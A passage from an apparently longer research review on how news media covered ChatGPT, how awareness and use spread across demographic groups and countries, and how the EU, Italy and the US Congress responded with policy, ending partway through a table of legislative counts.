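The researchers estimated the probability that people who did not yet know of ChatGPT would hear of it by the next wave. With everything else at its average, this was 45 percent for people whose exposure was one standard deviation below the mean and 54 percent for those one standard deviation above it. Education mattered more, as the odds of learning about ChatGPT were about two and a half times as high for highly educated people as for those with a medium level of education. Frequent Twitter users also learned sooner, but there was no clear evidence that people who watched more television news did. The researchers measured how often people watched television news but did not analyse what the programmes reported.

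The link with newspapers and news sites is credible but hard to interpret. Data on reading habits came from a single survey wave, so a person's measured exposure could change only when outlets published more or fewer articles. The model therefore mainly compares heavy readers with light ones, and heavy readers may also be more curious and have more friends who discuss the news. Dubèl and colleagues controlled for education, enthusiasm for technology and digital skills, which removes some of these differences but probably not all.

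### Could the survey have missed an effect on opinion?

The survey is fairly good evidence against a large effect of news on opinion. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to positive sentences was associated with views 0.04 standard deviations more favourable, with a standard error of 0.03. The true effect could plausibly be zero or as high as 0.1 standard deviations. People who read a lot see more positive, neutral and negative sentences, so it is hard to separate the effect of each kind.

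A more serious problem is that the models could not detect first impressions. They predicted each person's opinion from their opinion one wave earlier, so that people who chose a newspaper because it matched their views would not seem to have been persuaded by it. This is sensible, but it excludes everyone who had only just heard of ChatGPT. The models use 1,916 observations, exactly the number of cases in waves 3 to 5 in which someone already knew about ChatGPT in the previous wave. If an article introduced people to ChatGPT and made them suspicious of it, that suspicion would count as their starting opinion.

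The two opinion trends that contradicted the hypotheses should be read with some caution, because the models use wave 2 only as a starting point and the trends cover wave 3 onwards. Between waves 2 and 3, the averages moved as they would in a moral panic. People expected ChatGPT's effect on society to be larger, by about a third of a point, and worse, by about a quarter of a point. Expectations of how good or bad the effect would be then recovered, while its expected size stayed near the new level. The change was far too small to call a panic, but it may have been a small, temporary scare, since GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and Italy's ban on ChatGPT were all in the news around wave 3. People who had just heard of ChatGPT could also have caused part of the change, because the averages include them.

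The survey and the news sample both missed December 2022, when ChatGPT first became news. By the time of the survey, more than half of the respondents had already heard of it. If Dutch coverage became more negative at the launch and then stayed that way, the researchers would have found no trend during 2023. This may have happened, at least outside the Netherlands. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo that compared newspaper headlines before and after the launch and found more negative ones afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues found a similar increase in language about danger.

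Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for why there was no panic. Earlier panics mostly concerned vulnerable groups, especially children, whereas people expected ChatGPT to affect highly skilled workers. Journalists and politicians may also have learned to respond to new technology more calmly. Or it may be too early, and a panic could still come once children use chatbots more. They acknowledge that without a panic they could not test whether the news media drive one.

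Experiments show that news can change opinions of AI under the right conditions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021). People who saw AI presented as technological progress became more supportive of related policies, while those who saw an emphasis on risk became less supportive. This is compatible with the Dutch result, because participants in an experiment see a single message and usually answer soon afterwards, while newspaper readers see a mixture over several weeks. The review also cites an American survey by Nah and colleagues (2024), in which use of AI news could be associated with both more trust and more fear. These responses could cancel out on a single scale from "worse" to "better".

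### China, where few people could use ChatGPT

Coverage may have mattered more in China, because most people there could not easily try ChatGPT themselves. Chen, Chen and Lu (2025) report in *Buzz Across Borders* that China still ranked first in the world for online searches for "ChatGPT". If that ranking comes from Google Trends, it is weak evidence of ordinary Chinese people's interest, because China blocks Google and the few who get around the block are hardly typical.

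Chen and colleagues wanted to explain what they call a media hype. The Dutch media scholar Peter Vasterman uses this term for a wave of news that feeds on itself and grows out of proportion to the events behind it. Once a subject is popular, editors accept stories about it that they would normally reject, and outlets copy each other to keep up. The researchers also looked for intermedia influence, which occurs when coverage or discussion in one medium affects how much there is in another.

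They collected four sets of material that mentioned ChatGPT between 30 November 2022 and 30 November 2023:

- 30,061 posts by Chinese news organisations on Weibo;
- 226,374 posts by other Weibo users;
- 71,457 English-language news articles from around the world;
- 807,508 Facebook posts, which stood in for social media outside China.

English-language news and Facebook picked up the subject soon after the launch. Chinese news organisations and Weibo users paid little attention until late January, and then all four rose to a peak in February. To test whether the other three influenced the amount of Chinese news, the researchers used a vector autoregression. This kind of model predicts today's value of a series from the recent past of that series and of the others. For Chinese news, it looks roughly like this:

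$$\Delta n_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{5} a_k\,\Delta n_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} b_k\,\Delta w_{t-k} + \dots + e_t$$

The left side is the daily change in the number of Chinese news posts. The first sum contains the same change on each of the previous five days, and the second contains the changes in posts by other Weibo users. The dots stand for similar terms for English-language news and Facebook, and *e* is the prediction error. A Granger test checks whether the prediction gets clearly worse when all the *b* terms are set to zero. If it does, those users' posts help predict the next few days of news beyond what past news can predict.

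All three sources helped to predict Chinese news, but the evidence was much stronger for Weibo (F = 13.73, p < 0.001) than for Facebook (F = 2.92, p = 0.013) or English-language news (F = 2.24, p = 0.050). The English-language result is borderline and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running three tests. The published table also lists ten terms for the Weibo test and five for each of the others, with no explanation for the difference.

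These F values measure the strength of the evidence for a link, not how many extra news stories tended to follow a thousand extra Weibo posts. Chen and colleagues calculated impulse responses, which estimate how one series changes after a jump in another, but did not report the results. They also reported no test of the reverse direction, from Chinese news to Weibo users. Influence may well have run both ways, and the news may even have been the stronger influence.

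One series can predict another without causing it. When Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing on 7 February, Weibo users could comment within minutes, while some newsrooms took until the next day. Weibo posts would then predict news stories even if no journalist had read them. People also discuss planned events beforehand, which can make their posts appear to drive the coverage. Daily totals hide any influence that takes only a few hours. The Chinese news in this study also consists of Weibo posts, so anything that made the platform busier could have increased both news posts and users' posts.

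### What Chinese outlets copied

The posts themselves contain more direct evidence of copying. Chen and colleagues examined 2,259 news posts from 27 January to 9 February 2023, when Chinese coverage grew fastest. Commercial finance and technology outlets posted the most, led by the financial news service Cailian Press with 80 posts and Sina Tech with 64. No Communist Party outlet was among the ten most active accounts.

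News outlets shared hashtags, which on Weibo can be as long as a headline. They used one about Microsoft adding ChatGPT to Bing up to 86 times. Many of the most widely shared posts were about ERNIE Bot, a chatbot the Chinese search company Baidu was preparing, and three outlets published essentially the same post with the same video. These posts often presented ERNIE Bot as a Chinese challenge to OpenAI and Google, which made the subject a contest, as it had been with Sputnik and AlphaGo.

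This is good evidence that outlets imitated each other, but weaker evidence of hype in Vasterman's sense. Microsoft and Baidu made important announcements in those two weeks, and the most popular hashtag appeared in at most 4 percent of the posts. Showing that coverage was out of proportion would require an independent idea of how much coverage ChatGPT deserved, and people disagreed about that in early 2023.

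Chen and colleagues also found that Chinese news dealt more with technology companies, and English-language news more with education, risks and regulation. Most of these differences were only one to four percentage points, although they were statistically significant because the samples were so large. The clearest difference was in education, which accounted for 16.2 percent of English-language articles and 10.9 percent of Chinese ones. However, the topic labels are probably unreliable. The software assigned 14.9 percent of English-language articles to the Chinese technology industry and 14.6 percent to the American one, and news outside China is unlikely to have covered the two about equally.

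### Did the press hype ChatGPT?

Many scholars take it for granted that journalists hype AI. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, describes hype as a "pervasive system" embedded in journalism's norms and working conditions and in the technology industry's rhetoric. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (2026) examines how African online news produces and sustains hype, and so assumes that it does. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) describes how coverage in Chile first repeated the industry's enthusiasm and later became more critical.

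Two studies of leading newspapers dispute this view. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It defines hype differently from Vasterman, as a combination of rising media attention and grand promises, such as comparisons between AI and the discovery of fire. Most of the articles contained no such language. Where it appeared, it was often limited to one or two sentences and linked to someone from the company developing the product. Complaints that AI had failed to meet expectations were more common. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks outweighed benefits in 37 percent, but only five articles mentioned massive job losses.

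However, all 208 articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot show whether the press hyped it. They do suggest that these newspapers had not spent the previous year telling readers to expect a revolution. Coverage of AI had peaked in 2019 and then declined, although Corvinus University of Budapest quotes Vicsek as saying that attention was rising again by the time of the launch. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles published after the launch but did not analyse their content. They thought the volume in 2023 might have been high enough for what they call "massive-scale hype", but volume is only part of their definition.

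Their results also show how hype could get into the news. Benefits outweighed costs in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, but in only 12 percent of articles that quoted no such people. The sources may have influenced the tone, but the subject probably did too, since a reporter is probably more likely to call an AI product's maker for a story about a new product than for one about a wrongful arrest. Some journalists also added criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38 percent of those in the *New York Times* emphasised costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

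João Magalhães and Rik Smit read coverage of AI from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch, in the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. They found fascination with ChatGPT but also a good deal of doubt, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. All three newspapers conveyed "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will change everything but nobody knows how. Journalists described a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

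Whether this counts as hype depends on the definition. Vicsek and colleagues measured enthusiastic hype, which this is not, but they also mention "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of what AI will be able to do with warnings of catastrophe. Comparisons with nuclear weapons come close to that. Vicsek and colleagues suspect that doomsday hype became more common after ChatGPT's release. A newspaper can therefore criticize AI companies and still exaggerate how powerful their products are.

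Despite his results, Magalhães still criticizes journalists. He argues that they served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the way those companies were introducing it. Counting positive and negative sentences would not detect this problem, because an article can be entirely negative about ChatGPT and still leave the impression that nobody could have stopped it.

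## When did different groups first hear of ChatGPT and try it?

Most American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its launch, but more than three years later fewer than half of them used it. Hearing of a technology, trying it and using it regularly are separate steps, and studies of first tweets about ChatGPT don't measure any of them.

### How news spreads, and how new products spread

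Communication researchers have long studied how quickly people learn of major news and from whom. *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (Deutschmann and Danielson, 1960) compared how news spread of events such as President Eisenhower's stroke and the launch of the first American satellite. Most people first heard of these events from television, radio or a newspaper, then discussed them with others.

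By contrast, Sheatsley and Feldman's national survey, *The Assassination of President Kennedy* (1964), found that about two thirds of Americans knew of the November 1963 shooting within half an hour and more than nine in ten within two hours. Roughly half had heard the news from another person. Also in 1964, Bradley Greenberg compared 18 news events and found that word of mouth matters most for the biggest stories and for very small ones that interest only a few people.

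By comparison, news of ChatGPT spread slowly. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports a survey of 10,701 adults in mid-March 2023, about 15 weeks after the launch. It found that 58 percent had heard of ChatGPT, close to the Dutch figure from a few weeks earlier, and 42 percent had heard nothing about it.

Research on innovations also covers what people do after they hear of them. In an early and influential study, Ryan and Gross (1943) interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid maize, a more productive kind of seed. On average, the farmers adopted the seed about nine years after first hearing of it, according to Everett Rogers, who built a general theory from such studies in *Diffusion of Innovations* (first published in 1962). Farmers most often heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours were more likely to persuade them.

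Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopted: the first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. Because these categories are based only on timing, they cannot explain why people adopted. Applying them also requires knowing how many people will eventually adopt. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT. If all adults eventually use it, the late majority had not yet started. If only 80 percent ever do, the people using it in February were already 55 percent of all eventual users, and the late majority had started.

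### Outside influence and imitation

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass expressed the difference between hearing from salesmen and hearing from neighbours as an equation:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and 1 − *F* is the share who have not. *p* measures outside influence, such as advertising and news, which does not depend on how many people have adopted. *q* measures imitation. Because *q* is multiplied by *F*, imitation has no effect at first, and its effect grows as more people adopt.

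Suppose 1,000 people will eventually adopt a product, with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 per week. About 20 people adopt in the first week, nearly all through outside influence. Once 300 have adopted, each remaining person has a weekly chance of adopting of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.14. About 98 of the other 700 then adopt in a week, 14 through outside influence and 84 through imitation. New adoptions peak at about 110 a week after seven weeks, then fall because few people are left to adopt. Without imitation, new adoptions would fall from the first week.

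If *p* is zero, the equation becomes the S-curve that Alipour and colleagues fitted to first posts about ChatGPT. In a Bass model, this curve would mean that all the growth came from imitation, but news coverage was also rising. So a good fit is not evidence that people copied each other.

Bass kept outside influence constant, which suits steady advertising better than news. Toole, Cha and González let it vary in *Modeling the Adoption of Innovations in the Presence of Geographic and Media Influences* (2012). They studied how Twitter spread across American cities in its first few years, using a simulation in which people influenced their friends, who mostly lived nearby. They added a media agent that gave Twitter more coverage as more people joined, and this coverage led still more people to join. They estimated that the media made Twitter's user base two to four times as large as it would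 otherwise have been.

That estimate depends on how well their model represents Twitter without news coverage, which nobody could observe. But the feedback they describe very likely occurred with ChatGPT too, because news outlets quickly began reporting how many people were using it.

### Where the early user figures come from

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced on Twitter that it had passed one million users. The figure is probably reliable for sign-ups because OpenAI could count its own accounts, though no outsider checked it and one person could open several accounts. It is a poor measure of use because it includes people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned. Popular charts compare the five days with the three and a half years Netflix took to reach one million, but Netflix's first million were paying subscribers.

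The figure of 100 million users in two months came from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. At the start of February 2023, they published an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January, with about 13 million different visitors a day. They used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Similarweb extrapolates from a sample, and someone who opened ChatGPT at home and at work could count twice. Some visitors also found the service full and left. People soon repeated the estimate as fact, and even Pew Research Center repeated it without naming the source.

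Pew's survey found that 14 percent of American adults, about 36 million people, had used ChatGPT by mid-March, which makes a worldwide total of around 100 million plausible. But the survey took place six weeks after the end of January and counted everyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, so it is only a rough check on that total.

OpenAI announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of usage records by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reported 700 million for July 2025. OpenAI reported 900 million for February 2026. These figures are more reliable than the UBS estimate because they come from the service's own records, but they still count accounts rather than people, and only OpenAI can verify them.

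### The years between hearing and using

Pew Research Center repeated its questions about ChatGPT several times.

| Survey | Had heard nothing about ChatGPT | Had used it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 42% | 14% |
| July 2023 | 27% | 18% |
| February–March 2024 | 34% | 23% |
| February–March 2025 | 20% | 34% |

The share who had heard nothing about ChatGPT rose by seven points between July 2023 and early 2024. A few people may have forgotten the name, but most of that rise must come from the surveys themselves, so small differences between waves are weak evidence of real changes in awareness.

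Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's newest report on the subject, and found that 44 percent used ChatGPT. Half of American adults had heard of it by March 2023 at the latest, but 35 months later fewer than half used it. Pew asked in 2026 whether people "ever use" ChatGPT, whereas it had previously asked whether they had ever used it. Someone who tried it once and gave up might now answer no, so the share who have tried it is probably higher than 44 percent.

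In the same survey, 49 percent of adults used some chatbot, but about 34 percent used one at least several times a week and about 24 percent used one daily.

Most people who do not use chatbots have heard of them. By 2026, only 13 percent of all adults had heard nothing about chatbots. Among non-users, 60 percent cited lack of interest as a major reason, about twice the share who cited not knowing how to use them. Two thirds thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year. More news about chatbots would probably not change their minds.

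Awareness and use of generative AI also grew in other countries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2024, 78 percent of respondents had heard of at least one generative AI tool, 40 percent had used one and 18 percent used one weekly. A year later, the figures were 90, 61 and 34 percent. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that weekly use in these countries reached 51 percent in 2026. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) found that daily use rose from 7 percent in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025 and 28 percent in 2026.

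If weekly use grew evenly between the last two surveys, it passed 40 percent in late 2025, about a year and a half after the share who had ever used such a tool was at 40 percent. Moving from trying AI to using it every week therefore seems to take less time than moving from hearing of it to trying it.

### Faster than the computer and the internet?

Nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Only 20 percent had used the internet after two years, and the same share had used the personal computer after three. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the figure for generative AI at 54.6 percent in August 2025.

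These comparisons depend on the starting dates. The economists count from ChatGPT's launch, the release of IBM's first personal computer in 1981, and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, although all three technologies had earlier users. Cost matters more than the choice of dates. A computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. Generative AI did spread faster, but partly because computers and the internet were already widespread.

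Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts American adoption at 62 percent in May 2026, compared with Pew's 49 percent in February. Some of the difference may be because the Stanford figure excludes people over 64. Pew's figure would be about 56 percent without that group.

The surveys differ more on daily use than on how many people use AI at all, so their estimates of daily use deserve less trust. According to the Stanford lab, a quarter of generative AI users use it every day, but in Pew's survey about half of chatbot users do.

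### Age and education

In the United States, use of ChatGPT differs most by age, as Pew Research Center's figures show.

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

The gap between people under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 narrowed from 17 percentage points in 2025 to 6 in 2026. People aged 50 to 64 are more than two years behind the youngest group. They reached 37 percent in 2026, about the same as people under 30 in late 2023.

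Adults under 30 were eight times as likely as those over 64 to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and three times as likely to use it in 2026, but the gap between the two groups grew from 29 to 42 percentage points. Such a large age difference is unusual, because Rogers found no consistent relation between age and early adoption in the studies he reviewed.

In other countries, too, older people use chatbots much less than younger people. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* found from February 2026 web traffic that more than half of people aged 25 to 34 used chatbots, compared with about 8 percent of those 65 and over. Web traffic may miss people who only use an app. In the United Kingdom, ChatGPT reached nearly six in ten people aged 15 to 24 and a third of everyone online, according to Ipsos' *How deep is the UK’s generative AI divide?* (2026).

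American teenagers do not seem to have heard of ChatGPT before adults did. K-12 Dive reports that 67 percent of teenagers had heard of it in 2023, slightly below the figure for adults that July. The share of teenagers who used it for schoolwork then doubled within a year, from 13 to 26 percent.

Awareness of ChatGPT differed by education early on. In March 2023, about eight in ten Americans with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with 41 percent of those with a high school education or less. By early 2025, a majority at every level of education had heard of it, but use still varied widely. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* found that 52 percent of people with a postgraduate degree had used it, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school education or less. There was a similar difference by income in 2026, when 66 percent of people with upper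 incomes and 41 percent of those with lower incomes used a chatbot.

### Men and women

The gap between men and women has closed the most. Chatterji and colleagues compared users' first names with lists of typically masculine and feminine names, and found that about 80 percent of active users had masculine names in the first months after the launch. By mid-2025, slightly more than half had feminine names. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) analysed newer OpenAI data, in which people with feminine names sent 51.8 percent of requests in September 2026, up from 42.2 percent in July 2024. That share could have risen because more women joined or because women who already used ChatGPT began to use it more. The data exclude business accounts.

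In Pew's surveys, the share of American men who had used a chatbot was 11 points higher than the share of women in 2024. By 2026, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women had used one, and equal shares used ChatGPT. Men were still more likely to use a chatbot daily (27 percent, compared with 20 percent of women). These results may be consistent with OpenAI's data, which are worldwide and cover only ChatGPT. More men than women used Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude, so part of men's daily use would not appear in OpenAI's records.

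Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, found a much larger gap in Denmark. They surveyed 18,000 people in 11 occupations whose work ChatGPT could plausibly help with, and linked the answers to government records. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Humlum told PsyPost that these results cover ChatGPT's first year and that the gaps could have narrowed or widened since.

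The Danish study also tested whether a lack of information held people back. The researchers told some workers, chosen at random, how much time ChatGPT could save them, but this did not significantly change how many used it. Workers more often mentioned employers' restrictions or a need for training. At least in these jobs, knowing that ChatGPT was useful did not seem to remove the practical obstacles to using it.

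### Occupations and countries

About half of the workers in Denmark had used ChatGPT at some point, Humlum told Chicago Booth, but only about a third of those were still active, and 7 percent paid for a subscription. Younger workers were more likely to have used it for work, by 0.7 percentage points for each year of age, or 14 points for a 20-year difference.

Use varied even more by occupation. Journalists and marketing specialists were the most likely to have used ChatGPT, at about 64 percent, compared with about 18 percent of financial advisers and accountants, according to Futurism. All 11 occupations were chosen because ChatGPT could help with their tasks, so its usefulness alone does not explain who used it.

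In the United States, 8 percent of employed adults had used ChatGPT for work in March 2023 and 28 percent by early 2025. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* cites a study by Bick and colleagues, which found that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs by early 2026, compared with an average of 32 percent in six European countries. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT daily, compared with 2 percent of people in France and the United Kingdom and 1 percent in Japan.

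Rich countries lost some of their lead, however. Chatterji and colleagues found that by 2025 use was growing especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. Fast growth is easier from a low starting level, so those countries had not necessarily caught up.

### Did the people who posted first also use it first?

Very few ChatGPT users posted about it on Twitter in its first two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues counted about 1.6 million Twitter users who mentioned ChatGPT by 1 February 2023. If UBS's estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users in January is roughly right, then at most about one in sixty posted about it on Twitter, even assuming that everyone who posted had tried it. So even a complete record of Twitter would be much better evidence of who discussed ChatGPT early on than of who used it.

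The two groups probably overlapped among programmers, who tended to post early and could easily test ChatGPT on their own work. The overlap is less clear among professional writers, who tended to post slightly later than others. Yet the Danish survey found that journalists and marketing specialists were the heaviest users. These findings may be compatible, because the survey recorded whether people had used ChatGPT but not when they started.

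How early people in a country tweeted about ChatGPT is also a poor guide to how much they use generative AI. People in Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among the first to tweet about ChatGPT, but in 2026 workers in the six European countries studied, including these four, used generative AI less on average than Americans did.

Groups that adopt ChatGPT early can still be pessimistic about AI. Americans under 30 have used ChatGPT more than any other age group since at least 2023, but in 2026 they were also the most pessimistic. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 14 percent expected a positive one. Some of these pessimists must use chatbots themselves, since 66 percent of the group do, and at least three quarters of the young users must have given an answer other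 than "positive".

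## Did attention to ChatGPT move governments to act?

Attention to ChatGPT helped lead the European Parliament to rewrite part of a law already under way. In the United States, it helped make AI a regular subject of congressional hearings, but Congress passed very few AI laws. Governments had been working on AI policy for years before November 2022, so the number of AI laws since then is a poor measure of the launch's effect. Individual decisions are better evidence because one can check what officials were reacting to and whether someone had already written a solution.

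### What governments were already doing

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a policy paper on AI in 2020 and proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Pingen's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Officials had consulted thousands of experts over three years, and Margrethe Vestager, the head of EU digital policy, called the draft "future-proof", according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. The draft regulated AI mainly by its intended use, so software that ranks job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme, and the draft did not mention the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

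Some governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT's launch. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, agreed on its version of the law on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch. Its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), mentions new provisions on "general purpose AI". Twenty-seven governments could hardly have negotiated these in six days, so the work must have begun earlier. Under the provisions, some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose ones, but only after officials had held a consultation, assessed the likely impact and written a further legal act.

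AI had also reached the American policy agenda without much help from focusing events. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applied Kingdon's three streams to 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020, and found little attention to focusing events or to indicators of social and ethical problems. Worldwide, legislatures passed more AI-related laws in 2022 than in 2023 or 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. ChatGPT cannot explain the 2022 total, because it existed for only the last month of that year.

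### How the European Parliament changed its mind

In February 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, did not plan to write detailed rules for it. He said that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). Early that year, he and the other leading member, Brando Benifei, did propose classing systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk, as Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence* reports. The proposal was a reaction to the new chatbots, but it only added an item to the existing high-risk list.

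By April they wanted more. New systems such as ChatGPT led members to postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. Reuters learned from four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks that a small group had worked out the new rules in 11 days. On 17 April, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material they had used to train their models. Axel Voss, a conservative member, wanted companies to ask the owners' permission first, but the others thought this was too restrictive.

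The European Parliament's political groups reached a deal on 27 April. Some members had favoured a separate law, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. When two committees approved the text on 11 May, Euronews (2023) singled out the new duties for models like ChatGPT. The full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28.

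The new rules applied to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called these rules perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. Developers would have to register their models in an EU database before releasing them, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*. Services such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had generated their content, guard against illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

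Officials openly cited ChatGPT. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a note that the Parliament's research service published on 31 March, mentions it in the first sentence. The note also lists solutions that specialists had already suggested, which differed considerably. Some academics wanted a separate risk category for general-purpose AI, while others wanted to regulate only its high-risk uses or start with a voluntary code of conduct. Birkland expects this variety in the early debate after a focusing event.

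The Parliament could act quickly because it already had a bill to amend, and lawmakers hoped to finish before the 2024 European elections. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was open, though the solution was only partly ready.

The Parliament still had to negotiate the new rules with national governments. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the opponents of the Parliament's approach. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects until a 36-hour negotiation ended in a compromise on 8 December 2023. The final law dropped the term "foundation model" but kept duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025.

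Without ChatGPT, the EU would very probably still have passed an AI Act, and the Act would probably have covered general-purpose AI. Judging by the Council's text, those provisions would have been vaguer and come into force later. This difference is the clearest effect of the launch on any major law.

### Was it the launch or what came after it?

Tudorache's remark in February is evidence against giving the launch all the credit. By then, ChatGPT had been in the news for two months, and he still did not think it needed its own rules. Before he changed course, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the open letter calling for a pause in AI training was in the news on 29 March, and Italy restricted ChatGPT a day later.

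The letter calling for a pause probably had some influence. In their own letter on 17 April, the dozen or so members drafting the AI Act agreed with parts of it and asked world leaders to hold a summit, but they did not adopt the pause. They may also have needed time, since parliaments seldom rewrite a bill within weeks.

These explanations are only partly alternatives to the launch. Italy's order was about ChatGPT, and a letter about language models would probably have had a much smaller audience a year earlier. GPT-4 is the strongest alternative because OpenAI was already developing it before the launch. But when Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, and others called for regulation, Reuters attributed their calls to the popularity of applications like ChatGPT, which suggests that wide use mattered more to them than a new model's abilities. This sequence fits fairly well with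 Kingdon's view that a focusing event rarely works alone.

### Italy used a law it already had

Italy acted much faster than the EU because it could use an existing law, the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation. On 30 March 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. His colleagues ratified the order on 8 April.

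The authority acted because of what OpenAI had done with people's data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although the service was meant for users over 13. A data breach on 20 March had also involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the Italian news agency AGI. The breach resembles the events in Birkland's theory more closely than the launch does, because it had a date and identifiable victims, and nobody had planned it.

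OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, give people a way to object, and ask users' ages. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

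ChatGPT's fame was probably not why the Italian authority acted, since in February it had already restricted Replika, a much less popular companion chatbot, partly because of the risks to children. But both orders came after ChatGPT's launch, so general interest in chatbots may have drawn the authority's attention to them.

### Many hearings and few laws in Washington

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman suggested that a federal agency should license the most capable models. The senators clearly had ChatGPT in mind, but they had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act to amend. Creating a licensing agency would have required a new law, and Congress did not pass one.

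Stanford HAI counts several kinds of legislative activity. Two of the measures below appear twice because the institute changed its method between editions.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide, first count | 1,247 | 2,175 | – | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide, second count | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
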